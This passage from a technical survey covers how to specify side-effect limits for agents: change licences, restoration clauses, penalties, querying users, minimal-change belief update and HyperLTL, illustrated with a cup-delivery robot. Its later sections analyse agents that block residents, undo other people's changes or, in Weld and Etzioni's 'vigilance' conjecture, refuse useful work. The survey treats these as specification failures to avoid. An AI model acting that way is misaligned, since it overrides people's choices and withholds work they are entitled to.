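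With *at_door* as the event, a licence plus a restoration clause accepts only C and D of the four plans. The restoration clause alone gives the same result here, but it would also accept plans that the licence rules out, such as opening the door an hour early and shutting it at the end.

| Treatment of *door* | Accepted plans | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Strict clause | none | nothing |
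| No clause | B, C, D | any use of the door |
| Licence | B, C, D | any use of the door while the robot is at it |
| Restoration clause | C, D | any use of the door, if it ends up shut |
| Licence and restoration clause | C, D | use of the door while the robot is at it, if it ends up shut |

A licence also restricts less than it appears to if the agent controls the event. A robot with another reason to open the study door can go and stand next to it. The best events to list are those the agent can't bring about without doing the task.

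### Putting prices on clauses

The remaining repair makes the clauses soft, so breaking one lowers the plan's score instead of failing the whole specification. Suppose a delivery earns 20 points, each step deducts 1, and plans A, B, C and D take 5, 7, 8 and 8 steps. Breaking the vase deducts v points, and leaving a door open at the end deducts d. Plan A then scores 15 − v − d, plan B scores 13 − d, and plans C and D score 12. The robot goes round the vase if v is more than 2 and shuts the door if d is more than 1.

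These thresholds depend on the floor plan. If the detour took ten steps instead of two, the robot would avoid the vase only if v were more than 10. Someone therefore has to choose a value for the vase, relative to steps and deliveries, that works in every hall.

What the penalty measures also matters. If a penalty of d applies once when the robot moves the door, plan B scores 13 − d and plan C scores 12 − d, so the robot never shuts the door. When d is more than 13, it doesn't deliver the cup. Applying the penalty to every movement is worse, because it lowers plan C's score to 12 − 2d. A soft clause for something the robot should put back has to compare its state at the end of the run with its state at the start.

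Weld and Etzioni considered utility functions for their software agents and decided against them. With a utility function, the agent has to search for the best plan, and in the worst case it must examine every plan. The constraints they chose instead can express less, but the agent can stop at the first plan that satisfies them and reaches the goal.

### Explanation closure

Change licences have the same form as an older device for the frame problem. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, wrote axioms that list every action capable of producing a given change. He called them *explanation closure* axioms and credited Andrew Haas with a similar proposal from 1987. One of them covers a robot R that stops holding an object x:

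$$\mathit{holding}(R,x,s) \land \neg\mathit{holding}(R,x,s') \land s' = \mathit{Result}(a,s) \;\rightarrow\; a \in \{\mathit{Putdown}(R,x),\, \mathit{Drop}(R,x)\}$$

If the robot holds a box and then walks across the room, the axiom implies that it is still holding the box, because walking is neither putting the box down nor dropping it. Like Reiter's successor state axioms, this axiom makes separate frame axioms unnecessary. Schubert argued that such lists of actions stay short because few actions change any given fact. He admitted that he couldn't make this claim fully precise, because it depends on what counts as a natural description of a domain.

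Explanation closure also avoids a mistake that minimizing change can cause. Suppose an object breaks when the robot drops it, but only if it is fragile, and nobody knows whether it is. Minimizing change implies that the object survived and was therefore not fragile. Schubert's axiom implies only that if it broke, the robot dropped it. A change licence similarly allows the door to move when the event occurs but doesn't require it to.

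Borgida and colleagues brought the idea to software in 1993, with a journal version in 1995, because specification writers lacked a way to state that a procedure changes nothing else. For example, a bank's specification could state that a balance changes only if *deposit* or *withdraw* runs, which implies that printing a statement leaves the balance alone. The axioms are in ordinary predicate logic, so they need no special theorem prover. If the specification is in a restricted language, an algorithm can generate them from each procedure's preconditions and postconditions. Borgida and colleagues add that the axioms help writers notice things they may have left out.

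Change licences generated in the same way would protect nothing. The generated list for *vase* contains the straight drive, so plan A and every other run of the model satisfy the resulting licence. This happens because explanation closure lists everything that can cause a change, while a licence must list only what is allowed to cause it. The algorithm can still produce a useful first draft, from which the author can remove causes such as the straight drive.

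A closed list suits a program because a program has a finite number of procedures and its author can search the code for everything that assigns to a variable. Causes of change are harder to list in a house, where draughts, children and cats can also move things. Schubert recognised this problem in his own axioms. He can't assert that the money in his pocket runs out only when he spends it, because somebody may steal it. Adding theft to the list doesn't help, because he can't rule out that a theft happened while he was waiting for a bus. One of his example axioms allows an object to move only if the robot walks and carries it. Applied to the world at large, this implies that nothing anywhere changes location while the robot picks up a box. He concluded that the method works well only where the relevant actions are fully and reliably known.

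In a task specification, an incomplete list fails differently. If a draught slams the study door while the robot is in the kitchen, the licence is violated through no fault of the robot, and an agent scored on the whole formula loses its reward for that run. Adding *draught* to the list helps here, because the licence is only checked against what happened, not used to predict it. But the robot then needs a sensor to detect draughts.

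### Asking which changes are allowed

An agent can ask the user about the changes that matter to its plan, so the user doesn't have to list every exemption in advance. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of a state into *free* ones, which the agent knows it may change, *locked* ones, which it knows it must not change, and *unknown* ones. The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. A linear program then finds the best policy that never enters a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value, which amounts to a strict clause on everything the agent lacks explicit permission to change.

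Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious for the user, so the agent first discards those that can't affect its choice. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a building with a carpet, three boxes and three doors. One door and one box are out of the way, so the best policy would never touch them, whatever the user allowed. The relevant features are the carpet, two boxes and one door. Their 16 subsets could each require a separate planning problem, but a pruning rule eliminates 11 of these problems.

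The agent may then ask one question about k of the relevant features. Let Φ_q be the features it asks about and Φ_c the features that the user in fact allows it to change. Write u(Φ_q, Φ_c) for the value of the best policy that the agent could follow after hearing the answer. The maximum regret of a question is how much worse it could turn out than some other question of the same size:

$$MR(\Phi_q) = \max_{\Phi_{q'},\,\Phi_c} \big[\,u(\Phi_{q'}, \Phi_c) - u(\Phi_q, \Phi_c)\,\big]$$

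The agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose a delivery robot knows a slow permitted route. Crossing a rug would save four steps and using a side door would save six, but the robot may ask about only one. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the user would have allowed only the side door, which gives a regret of six steps. If it asks about the door, the worst case is a regret of four. The criterion ignores probabilities, so the robot asks about the door even if this user nearly always wants it shut.

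Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a 6 × 6 grid. In each of 1,500 trials they placed ten carpets at random, and the robot's objective favored walking on them over walking around them. The robot didn't know which carpets it was allowed to dirty, but it always had one carpet-free path to its goal. The algorithm matched an exhaustive search over all questions in every case, while the search became much slower as k, the number of features in a question, grew. A greedy heuristic often did as well when k was small but fell behind as k increased. When k approached the number of unknown features, every method found good questions. The gap was largest when k was four and ten features were relevant.

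The authors prove that their algorithm minimizes maximum regret, so it was certain to score perfectly on that measure. The experiment is better evidence about computing time and how much worse a faster heuristic performs. The authors also tested expected regret, assuming a fixed probability that the user permits each change, and their method beat the heuristic except when that probability was very low or close to 1. No people answered questions in the experiment, so the results don't show whether users understand such questions or answer them reliably.

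The method also requires the agent to have a complete model of its environment, and the linear program can become intractable when there are many states. In the worst case, the number of planning problems doubles with each relevant feature. The main version treats every feature as either free or locked, which is too crude for a door. An extension adds *revertible* features, which work as if they had a restoration clause. With this extension, an agent using the greedy heuristic asked whether the door was a locked feature and whether it was revertible, because it might be allowed to leave the door open. An agent using the minimax method asked about the door and the carpet instead, since shutting a door takes only one extra step.

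The 2018 algorithm assumes that the agent starts with some permitted way to do the task, which the cup robot lacks when the study door is unknown. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) have the robot ask about one feature at a time until it finds a permitted policy or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the user. The policy must also reach the goal, which rules out standing still.

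To choose its questions, the robot computes *irreducible infeasible sets* of features. Each set blocks the task if all its features are locked but stops blocking it once any one is free. Suppose both routes to the study go through its door, but one also crosses a rug and the other requires moving a chair. The sets are {door} and {rug, chair}. The robot can do the task once it knows of a free feature in each set.

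An example in the paper has the same structure and shows why the order of questions matters. Suppose the door has a 50 per cent chance of being free, and the rug and the chair have 60 per cent each. A robot that picks the route most likely to be allowed, and asks first about the feature on it most likely to be free, starts with the rug or the chair and needs 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the door takes 1.7, because every route needs the door and the robot can stop asking if it is refused.

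### Consumed resources

Some tasks require using up things that cannot be restored, so a restoration clause for them cannot be satisfied. Weld and Etzioni give the example of eggs for an omelette. Suppose a kitchen has a dozen eggs and the specification has a proposition for each egg being whole. Strict clauses and restoration clauses both make the omelette impossible, while a licence that lets eggs break only during cooking permits the robot to break all twelve.

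The specification has to limit how many eggs may break. Using only the twelve propositions, it can set the limit at three by forbidding every combination of four broken eggs, which takes 495 clauses. Adding a counter to the state makes the specification shorter. In either case, the author has to know how many eggs an omelette takes and whether the robot might drop one.

Weld and Etzioni suggest marking valuable resources with a *min-consume* constraint, which would require the agent to use as little of them as possible. The specification's author then doesn't need to know the amount, but finding the plan that uses the least may again mean examining every plan, a problem Weld and Etzioni left open. Recharging a robot's battery only moves the consumption to the electricity meter, for which the specification may have no proposition.

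### Writing exemptions before knowing the plan

An author who already knew the acceptable plans could exempt exactly the changes those plans make. Exemptions are more useful if the author can write them first and let the planner find the plans. This is possible to some extent, because which changes a task *needs* is a separate question from which changes are *acceptable*.

A program can answer the first question from the model. The irreducible infeasible sets show that the robot needs to change the door and either the rug or the chair. They don't show whether a dirty rug is better than a moved chair, because that depends on the people in the house.

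Those people can often judge each change without seeing a plan. With ten propositions, they make ten decisions instead of considering 1,024 possible combinations of changes. This works only if the decisions are independent, as Zhang and colleagues assume in their main algorithm. Their example of an exception is a user who lets interior doors stay open as long as the exterior doors are shut. Opening either kind of door may be harmless, but opening both can let the cat out, and a list of separate exemptions can't exclude that combination.

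For routine work in a familiar building, an author can probably write most of the list in advance by type of object. Doors get a licence and a restoration clause, supplies get a limit, and anything fragile gets a strict clause. The same list can then be reused for many deliveries. In an unfamiliar setting, the author is more likely to run the planner, see it fail, delete a clause listed in the conflict report, and repeat until the planner finds a plan. The resulting exemptions are whatever that plan happened to need, so the author should review the plan itself before accepting them.

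## Choosing the outcome that changes least

Under a rule of minimal change, the author doesn't have to list exemptions or write a separate clause for the study door. Any proposition may change, but among the outcomes that complete the task, the agent has to choose one as close as possible to the starting state. If the robot can shut the study door afterwards, it does, because the outcome with a closed door is closer to the start. If the door jams open, every outcome includes an open door, and the robot can still deliver the cup.

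The rule depends on how "close" is defined. The standard definitions come from belief update, a theory of how to change a description of the world after learning that the world itself has changed.

### Updating a description of the world

*Compositional Belief Update* (Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier, 2014) illustrates the theory with an example from Katsuno and Mendelzon. Either a book or a magazine is on the floor, but not both, and nobody knows which. Someone orders a robot to put the book on the floor, and it does. If the book was already there, nothing changes and the magazine is still off the floor. If the magazine was there, both are now on the floor. An observer should therefore believe that the book is on the floor and have no opinion about whether the magazine is too.

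Belief *revision*, the older theory of how to handle new information about an unchanged world, gives a different answer. Only one of the two original possibilities has the book on the floor, so the observer would conclude that the magazine isn't there. That conclusion is correct if a friend reports where the book has been all along, but wrong if a robot has moved it.

Winslett's *possible models approach* of 1988 makes update precise. Let ψ be the old description, μ the new information, and Mod(φ) the set of states in which φ is true. Write diff(w, v) for the set of propositions on which states w and v disagree. From each possible starting state w, the approach keeps a state v in which μ is true unless some other such state u changes strictly less:

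$$\mathrm{Mod}(\psi \diamond \mu) = \bigcup_{w \in \mathrm{Mod}(\psi)} \{v \in \mathrm{Mod}(\mu) : \text{no } u \in \mathrm{Mod}(\mu) \text{ has } \mathrm{diff}(w,u) \subsetneq \mathrm{diff}(w,v)\}$$

One outcome changes less than another if what it changes is a strict subset of what the other changes. Changing only q is therefore less than changing both q and r, but neither more nor less than changing only r.

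Slota and Leite work through an example in *The Rise and Fall of Semantic Rule Updates Based on SE-Models* (2013) where ψ is p ∧ (q ≡ r) and μ is q ∨ r. The old description, ψ, allows two states, {p} and {p, q, r}. Six states satisfy μ, and from {p} they compare as follows.

| State | Propositions changed from {p} | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| {p, q} | q | yes |
| {p, r} | r | yes |
| {p, q, r} | q, r | no |
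| {q} | p, q | no |
| {r} | p, r | no |
| {q, r} | p, q, r | no |

In {p, q, r}, q ∨ r is already true, so the smallest change is no change at all. The updated description therefore allows {p, q}, {p, r} and {p, q, r}, even though {p, q, r} was rejected as an outcome from the other starting state. All three states keep p true, although q ∨ r does not mention p and no clause protects it.

### The postulates

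Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed eight conditions, U1 to U8, for any reasonable update operator. Four of them matter most for task specifications:

- U1: ψ ◇ μ implies μ, so the new information is true afterwards.
- U2: if ψ already implies μ, then ψ ◇ μ is equivalent to ψ, so nothing changes without need.
- U4: replacing ψ or μ by an equivalent formula gives an equivalent result.
- U8: (ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂) ◇ μ is equivalent to (ψ₁ ◇ μ) ∨ (ψ₂ ◇ μ), so each starting state has its own update.

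U3 requires the result to be satisfiable whenever ψ and μ are each satisfiable. U5 to U7 make the choices for different μ consistent with each other, as if they all came from one ordering of the states by closeness.

In Slota and Leite's statement of Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem, an operator satisfies all eight postulates if and only if one can assign to every state w an ordering of all states, with w strictly first, such that the operator always picks the first available states in that ordering. Winslett's comparison of difference sets is one of many such orderings. An operator whose ordering puts a broken vase closer to w than an open door also satisfies all eight. The postulates guarantee that the agent changes nothing when the task is already complete and chooses consistently when it isn't, but they don't determine which changes count as small.

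### Freeing only what the formula mentions

Winslett also described a simpler operator, the *standard semantics*. It lets the propositions that occur in μ take any values that make μ true and holds all others fixed:

$$\mathrm{Mod}(\psi \diamond_{ss} \mu) = \bigcup_{w \in \mathrm{Mod}(\psi)} \{v \in \mathrm{Mod}(\mu) : \mathrm{diff}(w,v) \subseteq \mathrm{atom}(\mu)\}$$

Here atom(μ) is the set of propositions that occur in μ. The two operators give the same result for the order to put the book on the floor. They differ in another example from Delgrande and colleagues, where neither item starts on the floor and the order is to put at least one of them there. The possible models approach predicts that exactly one will be on the floor, while the standard semantics also allows both to be there.

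For a task about the final state, the standard semantics is the same policy as a restoration clause on every proposition that the task doesn't mention, so it has the same weakness with tautologies such as *vase* ∨ ¬*vase*. Delgrande and colleagues prove that updating by a tautology under this semantics is equivalent to forgetting everything known about the propositions in it. The possible models approach avoids this problem because it satisfies U4. Fang and colleagues describe an intermediate approach from Herzig and Rifi, which allows only the propositions that the new information depends on to change.

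The immunity makes reasoning about updates harder to compute. Deciding whether a statement holds after ψ is updated with μ under the possible models approach is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP and co-NP. Slota and Leite note that this holds even if ψ is just a list of true propositions. Each candidate state must be checked against all the states that might be closer.

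### From beliefs to goals

The command in the book example reflects a link between belief update and action. Lang argues in *Belief Update Revisited* that belief update is a special case of predicting an action's result without feedback from the world. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe this action as "make μ true". If minimal change predicts what such an action does, it can also specify how to carry it out.

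The instruction differs from the prediction in two ways. When several states are equally close, an observer has to regard all of them as possible, whereas an agent may pick whichever it likes. An agent also needs a model of what it can bring about. Let s₀ be the starting state and E the set of final states that the agent can reach with plans that complete the task. A final state v in E is acceptable if

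$$\text{no } u \in E \text{ has } \mathrm{diff}(s_0,u) \subsetneq \mathrm{diff}(s_0,v)$$

In the house, plan A ends with two changes beyond the cup's arrival (*door* and *vase*), plan B with one (*door*), and plans C and D with none. The rule therefore permits either C or D, and it doesn't distinguish between them because no proposition represents the scratched floor. Adding *kitchen* to the vocabulary doesn't affect the result, because every delivery takes the cup out of the kitchen and so adds *kitchen* to all four difference sets. Minimal change therefore needs no exemption for *kitchen*, whereas the restoration clause on it ruled out every plan.

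The comparison uses only the first and last states, so the robot may open the door and switch on the lamp as long as it later shuts the door and switches the lamp off. Counting every proposition that changed at any time during the run would discourage temporary changes, but like a one-off penalty for moving the door, it would remove the robot's reason to shut the door again. It works better to compare the first and last states and use temporary changes only to break ties.

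The rule also uses the starting state as its baseline, which is reasonable in a house where only the robot acts. The next section covers the case where others act too.

### Inclusion and counting

Winslett's comparison leaves many outcomes unranked. If the robot must either break the vase or leave both the door open and the lamp on, the difference sets are {*vase*} and {*door*, *lamp*}. Neither contains the other, so both outcomes are acceptable, and a planner that prefers short plans may break the vase.

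Forbus's 1989 operator counts the changed propositions instead. Fang and colleagues compare the two definitions, which differ only in that Forbus compares the sizes of the difference sets and Winslett checks for containment. If an outcome has the fewest changes, its difference set can't strictly contain another outcome's, so inclusion also accepts every outcome that counting selects. In the vase example, counting selects the wrong outcome because it has one change and the right outcome has two.

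The same split appears in an example from Delgrande and colleagues, where a, b and c are all true and new information requires either a to be false or both b and c to be false. Comparing the sets of changes by inclusion keeps both outcomes, while counting the changes keeps only the one where a is false. If a means "the patient is alive" and b and c each mean that a lamp is on, counting selects the patient's death over two lamps going out, although the death is the more important change.

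When comparing sets of changes by inclusion fails, it permits too many outcomes, and the specification writer can see this because the planner reports several acceptable ones. Comparing the number of changes usually leaves fewer acceptable outcomes, so a wrong result is harder to notice.

### How the encoding changes the answer

The number of propositions that change depends on how the author chose to describe the world. Suppose the hall lamp has eight brightness levels, stored as a binary number in three propositions. The robot can see the vase well enough to avoid it only if it turns the lamp up from level 3 to level 4, and the lamp then has to stay there until morning. Going from 011 to 100 changes all three propositions. Breaking the vase changes only one, so a robot that minimises the count leaves the lamp alone and breaks the vase.

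If the lamp had been at level 4, turning it up to level 5 would have changed only one proposition (100 to 101), and the two outcomes would have tied. With a separate proposition for each of the eight levels, every adjustment changes two, so the crash is again the smaller change. The house and the robot's options are the same in all important respects across these versions. An author could protect the vase by adding propositions for "the vase is upright" and "the vase holds water", since a crash would then change three propositions.

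Inclusion is less sensitive to the encoding, but still depends on it. It accepts both outcomes in the first version because neither {*vase*} nor the set of three lamp propositions contains the other. But suppose the task is to set the lamp to any level other than 3. Levels 1, 2 and 7 each differ from 3 in a single binary digit, so inclusion accepts them and rejects level 4, even though it is adjacent to 3. With one proposition per level, inclusion accepts every level except 3.

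Minimal change gives the wrong result with the artificial vocabulary that has *match* in place of *door*, just as the restoration clause did. In that vocabulary, leaving the door open counts as no change, so plan B ranks above plans C and D.

Priorities remove some of this dependence. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues mention that Winslett refined her ordering by giving some propositions priority over others. In the house, the author could put *vase* in a first class and all other propositions in a second, and have the planner compare outcomes on the first class before the second. Any number of lamp propositions could then change to save the vase. But the author then has to rank the propositions by importance, which is part of the work minimal change was supposed to avoid.

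### Comparing a run with its alternatives

No single LTL formula can express minimal change for every house. The two houses that separated LTL from CTL prove this too. Plan B produces the same trace in the house with a working study door and in the one where the door jams once opened. In the second house, no outcome closer to the start is possible, but in the first, plan C is closer. Because the traces are the same, an LTL formula must either accept plan B in both houses or reject it in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

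The same argument applies to a reward function that depends only on the run. Plan B gets the same reward in both houses, whether or not the robot could have done better. A learning agent trained with a graded penalty for each change can still discover by trial which runs score best. But "least" then means least among the behaviour it has tried, and a run's reward doesn't show whether a closer outcome existed.

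There are three practical ways round this.

#### Optimisation

The author can keep F cup, or the stricter G(final → cup), as the goal and have the planner minimise a separate penalty for steps and changes. In every house, the penalty for one change must exceed the total penalty for the steps in any sensible plan. If no sensible plan takes more than 100 steps and each step adds 1, a penalty of 101 per change is enough. Unlike the penalties in the previous section, this one does not depend on the floor plan, but the robot will walk 90 extra steps to avoid leaving a lamp on. Klassen and colleagues have computed plans with the fewest side effects, and a later section gives their results.

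#### Computing a limit from the model

Here the author runs the planner with the added requirement that at most k of the other propositions differ at the end, starting with k = 0 and raising k until a plan exists. This requirement is an ordinary formula. The first k that works is the minimum for that house, which is 0 for the normal house and 1 for the house with the jamming door.

The limit must be recomputed whenever the model changes. Suppose the author computes k = 1 for the jamming door and reuses it after someone repairs the door. The robot can now drive straight through the vase, deliver the cup and shut the door, so breaking the vase is the only change. With the step counts from the previous section, this takes six steps, whereas going round the vase and leaving the door open takes seven, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan within the limit breaks the vase.

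To compare outcomes by inclusion, the author uses a list of clauses instead of the number. The author puts the propositions in order of importance and goes through them once, adding a restoration clause for each only if the planner can still find a plan. After n calls to the planner for n propositions, no further clause can be added. Every plan that satisfies the list then changes exactly the propositions without a clause, and no plan for the task changes a strict subset of them. The order settles ties, so if *vase* comes first, the robot protects the vase and leaves the door open or the lamp lit if necessary.

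For 20 propositions, this procedure takes 20 planner calls, even though there are over a million possible difference sets. Like k, the list is valid only for the model and starting state used to compute it.

#### Quantifying over traces

HyperLTL extends LTL with quantifiers over traces, so one formula can compare a run with its alternatives. Let T(π) mean that run π completes the task. Let c_p(π) be the negation of the restoration clause for p on run π, so that it is true if p doesn't settle at its starting value. If all runs start in the same state and a finished run stays in its last state forever, minimal change by inclusion is

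$$\exists \pi\, \forall \pi'.\; T(\pi) \land \Big(T(\pi') \rightarrow \bigvee_{p}\big(c_p(\pi') \land \neg c_p(\pi)\big) \lor \bigwedge_{p}\big(c_p(\pi) \rightarrow c_p(\pi')\big)\Big)$$

In words, there is a run π that completes the task, and every other run that completes it either changes something that π leaves unchanged or changes everything that π changes. The agent should follow π as its plan. The formula is the same for both houses because π′ ranges over whatever runs are possible in each house.

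A tool has to evaluate this formula on the model of the house that still includes all the robot's options. If someone fixes the robot's controller to plan A before checking, plan A is the only run left. No remaining run changes less, so the formula is true and plan A passes the check even though it breaks the vase.

The formula also assumes that the robot determines the outcome. If people in the house sometimes shut doors, then π′ can be a run in which one of them shut the study door. The robot's own run may then count as excessive only because nobody shut the door for it.

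### Which objections to minimal change matter for conduct

Many researchers reject minimal change as a theory of belief, and their counterexamples usually show that it predicts something false. Even where the prediction is false, "change as little as possible" can still be a reasonable instruction.

In a counterexample that Delgrande and colleagues borrow from earlier work, a coin is showing heads when someone tosses it where the observer can't see the result. The new information is that the coin shows heads or tails, which was already true, so U2 leaves the observer believing that it shows heads. This belief is absurd, but leaving the coin alone is exactly the right response to the instruction "see to it that the coin shows heads or tails". If the user wants a toss, the specification needs a proposition for the toss having happened, because the wish is about an event, not the coin's final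 state.

Herzig and Rifi's objection of 1999 concerns disjunctions. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues report their result that operators satisfying the postulates can't handle updates of the form "b or m" correctly, and name U5 as the culprit. U5 states that (ψ ◇ μ) ∧ φ implies ψ ◇ (μ ∧ φ). The book and the magazine show how this causes trouble:

1. Both items start off the floor, and the new information is b ∨ m, that at least one is now on it.
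2. Take φ to be b. Since (b ∨ m) ∧ b is equivalent to b, U5 requires every outcome of the first update in which b is true to be an outcome of updating by b alone.
3. Updating by b alone leaves the magazine where it was, off the floor.
4. So no outcome of updating by b ∨ m has both items on the floor.

An observer who hears that at least one of two items fell off a shelf can't rule out that both did. But a robot told to put at least one of them on the floor does well to move only one. This objection to minimal change therefore doesn't apply to task specifications, and neither does most of Herzig and Rifi's wider criticism. According to Delgrande and colleagues, Herzig and Rifi consider U2, U5 and U6 undesirable and U7 unimportant, but U2 and U5 yield sensible instructions in these examples.

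The objections about what is possible do carry over. U3 requires every satisfiable update to succeed, but Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues point out that one may want an update from "dead" to "alive" to fail. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, similarly find that update as it stands can't handle irreversible changes, such as a glass vase breaking. Their reconstruction of the theory has to treat every consistent sequence of states as possible, including one where the vase breaks and is later whole. An agent that aims for the nearest goal state in this sense may aim for one it can't reach, such as a delivered cup behind a door that has jammed open. Restricting the choice to E, the final states that the model allows, avoids this.

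That restriction doesn't make the distance itself account for irreversibility. Opening a door and breaking a vase each change one proposition, but only opening the door can be undone. Friedman and Halpern note that Katsuno and Mendelzon's distances need not be symmetric, so a specification writer could assign a larger distance to breaking the vase than to mending it. Winslett's and Forbus's measures are symmetric, so they don't make this distinction.

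Friedman and Halpern also show that update favors histories in which unusual events happen as late as possible. In their example, a woman parks her car with a full tank, goes indoors, and later finds the car where she left it, but then notices that the tank is no longer full. Her husband may have borrowed the car while she was indoors, but that would have been an early unusual event. In their reconstruction, update compares two histories at the first point where they differ and prefers the one that changes less there, so the woman would conclude that the fuel vanished after she came back out.

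An agent that minimises change one step at a time can choose a plan that causes more change overall. Suppose the robot can either switch on the hall lamp, steer round the vase and switch the lamp off on the way back, or enter the hall in the dark. At the first step, switching on the lamp changes one more proposition than leaving it off, so a step-by-step rule chooses the dark, and the robot breaks the vase a few steps later. Comparing the final states of complete plans favours using the lamp, because the lamp is off again at the end and the vase is intact. The risk is greatest in systems that replan after every action and measure change from the current state each time.

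### Repairing a design with the fewest edits

Work on repairing faulty systems also uses minimal change, and the similar vocabulary can mislead someone looking for a way to limit side effects. *CTL Model Update for System Modifications* (Zhang and Ding, 2011) starts from a model of a system and a CTL formula that the model violates. Its program changes as little of the model as possible to make the formula true.

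The model consists of states, transitions between them, and a label on each state that lists the propositions true there. Zhang and Ding allow five kinds of edit: adding a transition, removing a transition, changing a state's label, adding a state, and removing a state that has no transitions. One repaired model is at least as close to the original as another if, for each kind of edit, its set of edits is contained in the other's. If both relabel the same states, its changes to each label must also be contained in the other's. This applies Winslett's comparison to whole models, and Zhang and Ding prove that the resulting operator satisfies all eight postulates.

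Their first case is a microwave oven with seven states. The designer wants the food to heat eventually whenever someone starts the oven:

$$AG(\mathit{Start} \rightarrow AF\,\mathit{Heat})$$

AF means that every future leads to a state where *Heat* is true. The original design violates this formula because it has a loop through states 1, 2, 5 and 3 in which the oven never heats, although *Start* is true in states 2 and 5. The program finds two minimal repairs. One removes the transition from state 1 to state 2, so the oven never enters the faulty part of the loop. The other changes the labels of states 2 and 5, so the oven doesn't count as started there.

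Both repairs make sense while an engineer is still designing the oven, but neither limits what the oven does to the kitchen. The method counts edits to the system's description, not the changes the system makes to its surroundings, which a side-effect rule counts.

The method can go wrong when applied to the house. Suppose an author models the house, finds that AG vase is false because of the straight drive, and asks for a minimal repair. One candidate removes the transition for the straight drive, which the author could implement by forbidding that movement. Another relabels the state after the drive to mark the vase as intact. This repeats the mistake of protecting the vase in the model instead of the objective, and a planner that uses the new label will drive through the real vase.

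A few edits to a design can also change its behaviour greatly. Zhang and Ding's second case is an Andrew File System protocol that keeps a client's copy of a file consistent with the server's. Its model has 26 reachable states, six of which violate the required property, and 64 minimal repairs. One of these repairs removes transitions, so that six states that satisfied the property can no longer be reached from initial states that used to lead to them.

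Zhang and Ding therefore add a second criterion. They keep a minimal repair only if no other minimal repair preserves a strictly larger set of reachable states with unchanged labels. This reduces the 64 repairs to 36 and excludes the one that cut off the six states.

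## Separating the agent's changes from everyone else's

So far only the robot has changed anything in the house. Suppose a resident switches the hall lamp on while the robot is carrying the cup. The strict clause on *lamp* becomes false at that step, although the robot never touched the lamp. The restoration clause can still come true, but only if somebody switches the lamp off before the run ends, so the robot has a reason to switch it off and leave the resident without light. Minimal change has the same effect, because a final state with the lamp off is closer to the initial state.

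### The starting state as baseline

All three rules count changes relative to the starting state. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, considered a penalty for distance from the starting state and called it very naive. An agent with this penalty would resist change from any source, including nature and other agents.

Klassen and colleagues use the same comparison in their change-minimising plans. They reply that its naivety is less of a problem in classical planning, which assumes no other actors and no outside events. In their setting, other agents act only after the first has finished, like roommates who cook one after another in a shared kitchen. The defence works in that case, but it doesn't cover a delivery made while the residents are at home, because they can change things before the agent finishes.

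Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) produced the interference in a small simulation in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and a learning agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps with or without taking the dish off the belt. Three of the penalties tested used the starting state as their baseline. Two of them taught the agent to remove the dish, even at the best weight the experimenters found for each. The third measured only how hard it was to return to the starting state. Returning was impossible whatever the agent did, so this penalty was always at its maximum and had no influence on the agent's behaviour.

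A strict clause on *lamp* can fail in both ways. Before the resident reaches the switch, the robot has a reason to block her path. After she uses it, the clause is permanently false and no longer affects what the robot does.

Even rare changes make this failure common. Suppose a specification has strict clauses on 20 propositions, each of which flips by itself with probability 0.001 per step, independently of the others and of the robot. In 100 steps there are 2,000 chances for a flip, so the probability that every clause survives is

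$$0.999^{20 \times 100} = 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.135$$

However careful the robot is, it can improve on this only by preventing the flips. If it learns from a reward for satisfying the whole formula, it gets no reward for about 86 per cent of its perfectly careful deliveries. For a careful delivery to have a 95 per cent chance of satisfying the formula, each proposition could flip no more than about once in 39,000 steps on average.

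Restoration clauses hardly help. A proposition that flips an even number of times ends at its starting value, which happens with probability $(1 + 0.998^{100})/2 \approx 0.909$. If the robot leaves everything alone, the probability that all 20 propositions end at their starting values is about 0.149. The robot can make this much more likely by undoing other people's changes.

### Whose changes a clause covers

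Weld and Etzioni didn't intend their agent to clean up after others. In the text, they say that a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if none of its actions makes C false, but their formal definition compares each later state with the initial one. The two versions are equivalent if only the agent causes change, as they assume. If a resident switches on the lamp, ¬lamp becomes false without any action by the robot. This violates the formal definition but not the one in the text, so a programmer who implements the formula gets a stricter constraint.

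They also discuss *vigilance*, where an agent prevents a human from harming herself. A primitive form is the message asking you to confirm that you want to delete all your files. Each constraint could take an extra argument that specifies which agents it covers. With *self*, the agent is responsible only for its own changes. With *Sam*, it also cleans up after Sam and tries to prevent his safety violations, and with *everyone* it does this for the whole household.

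They expect trouble with the wider settings. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to achieve, so its tidying may conflict with their goals. It also can't easily tell when a person has finished, so it might clear the kitchen while she is still cooking. They conjecture that users would find vigilance extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also refuse useful work and spend all its time checking whether something dangerous is happening somewhere.

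A clause that mentions only the value of *lamp* restricts changes made by anyone (*everyone*), even if its author meant to restrict only the agent's changes (*self*). To express *self*, the author also has to refer to what causes a change.

### Assumptions placed before the guarantee

One repair is to assume that the residents leave the lamp switch alone and make the robot's guarantee depend on this. Let *press* mean that a resident is pressing the switch:

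$$G\,\neg\mathit{press} \;\rightarrow\; \big(F\,\mathit{cup} \land \text{inertia clauses}\big)$$

The vocabulary needs *press* because the robot could violate an assumption that the lamp stays off, just as it could violate G vase if that were an assumption. To exclude assumptions like these, *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that some implementation of the environment can satisfy the assumption. A reviewer can test this by swapping the roles in the synthesis tool and checking whether the residents can keep the assumption true whatever the robot does. G ¬press passes this test, but the assumption about the lamp fails.

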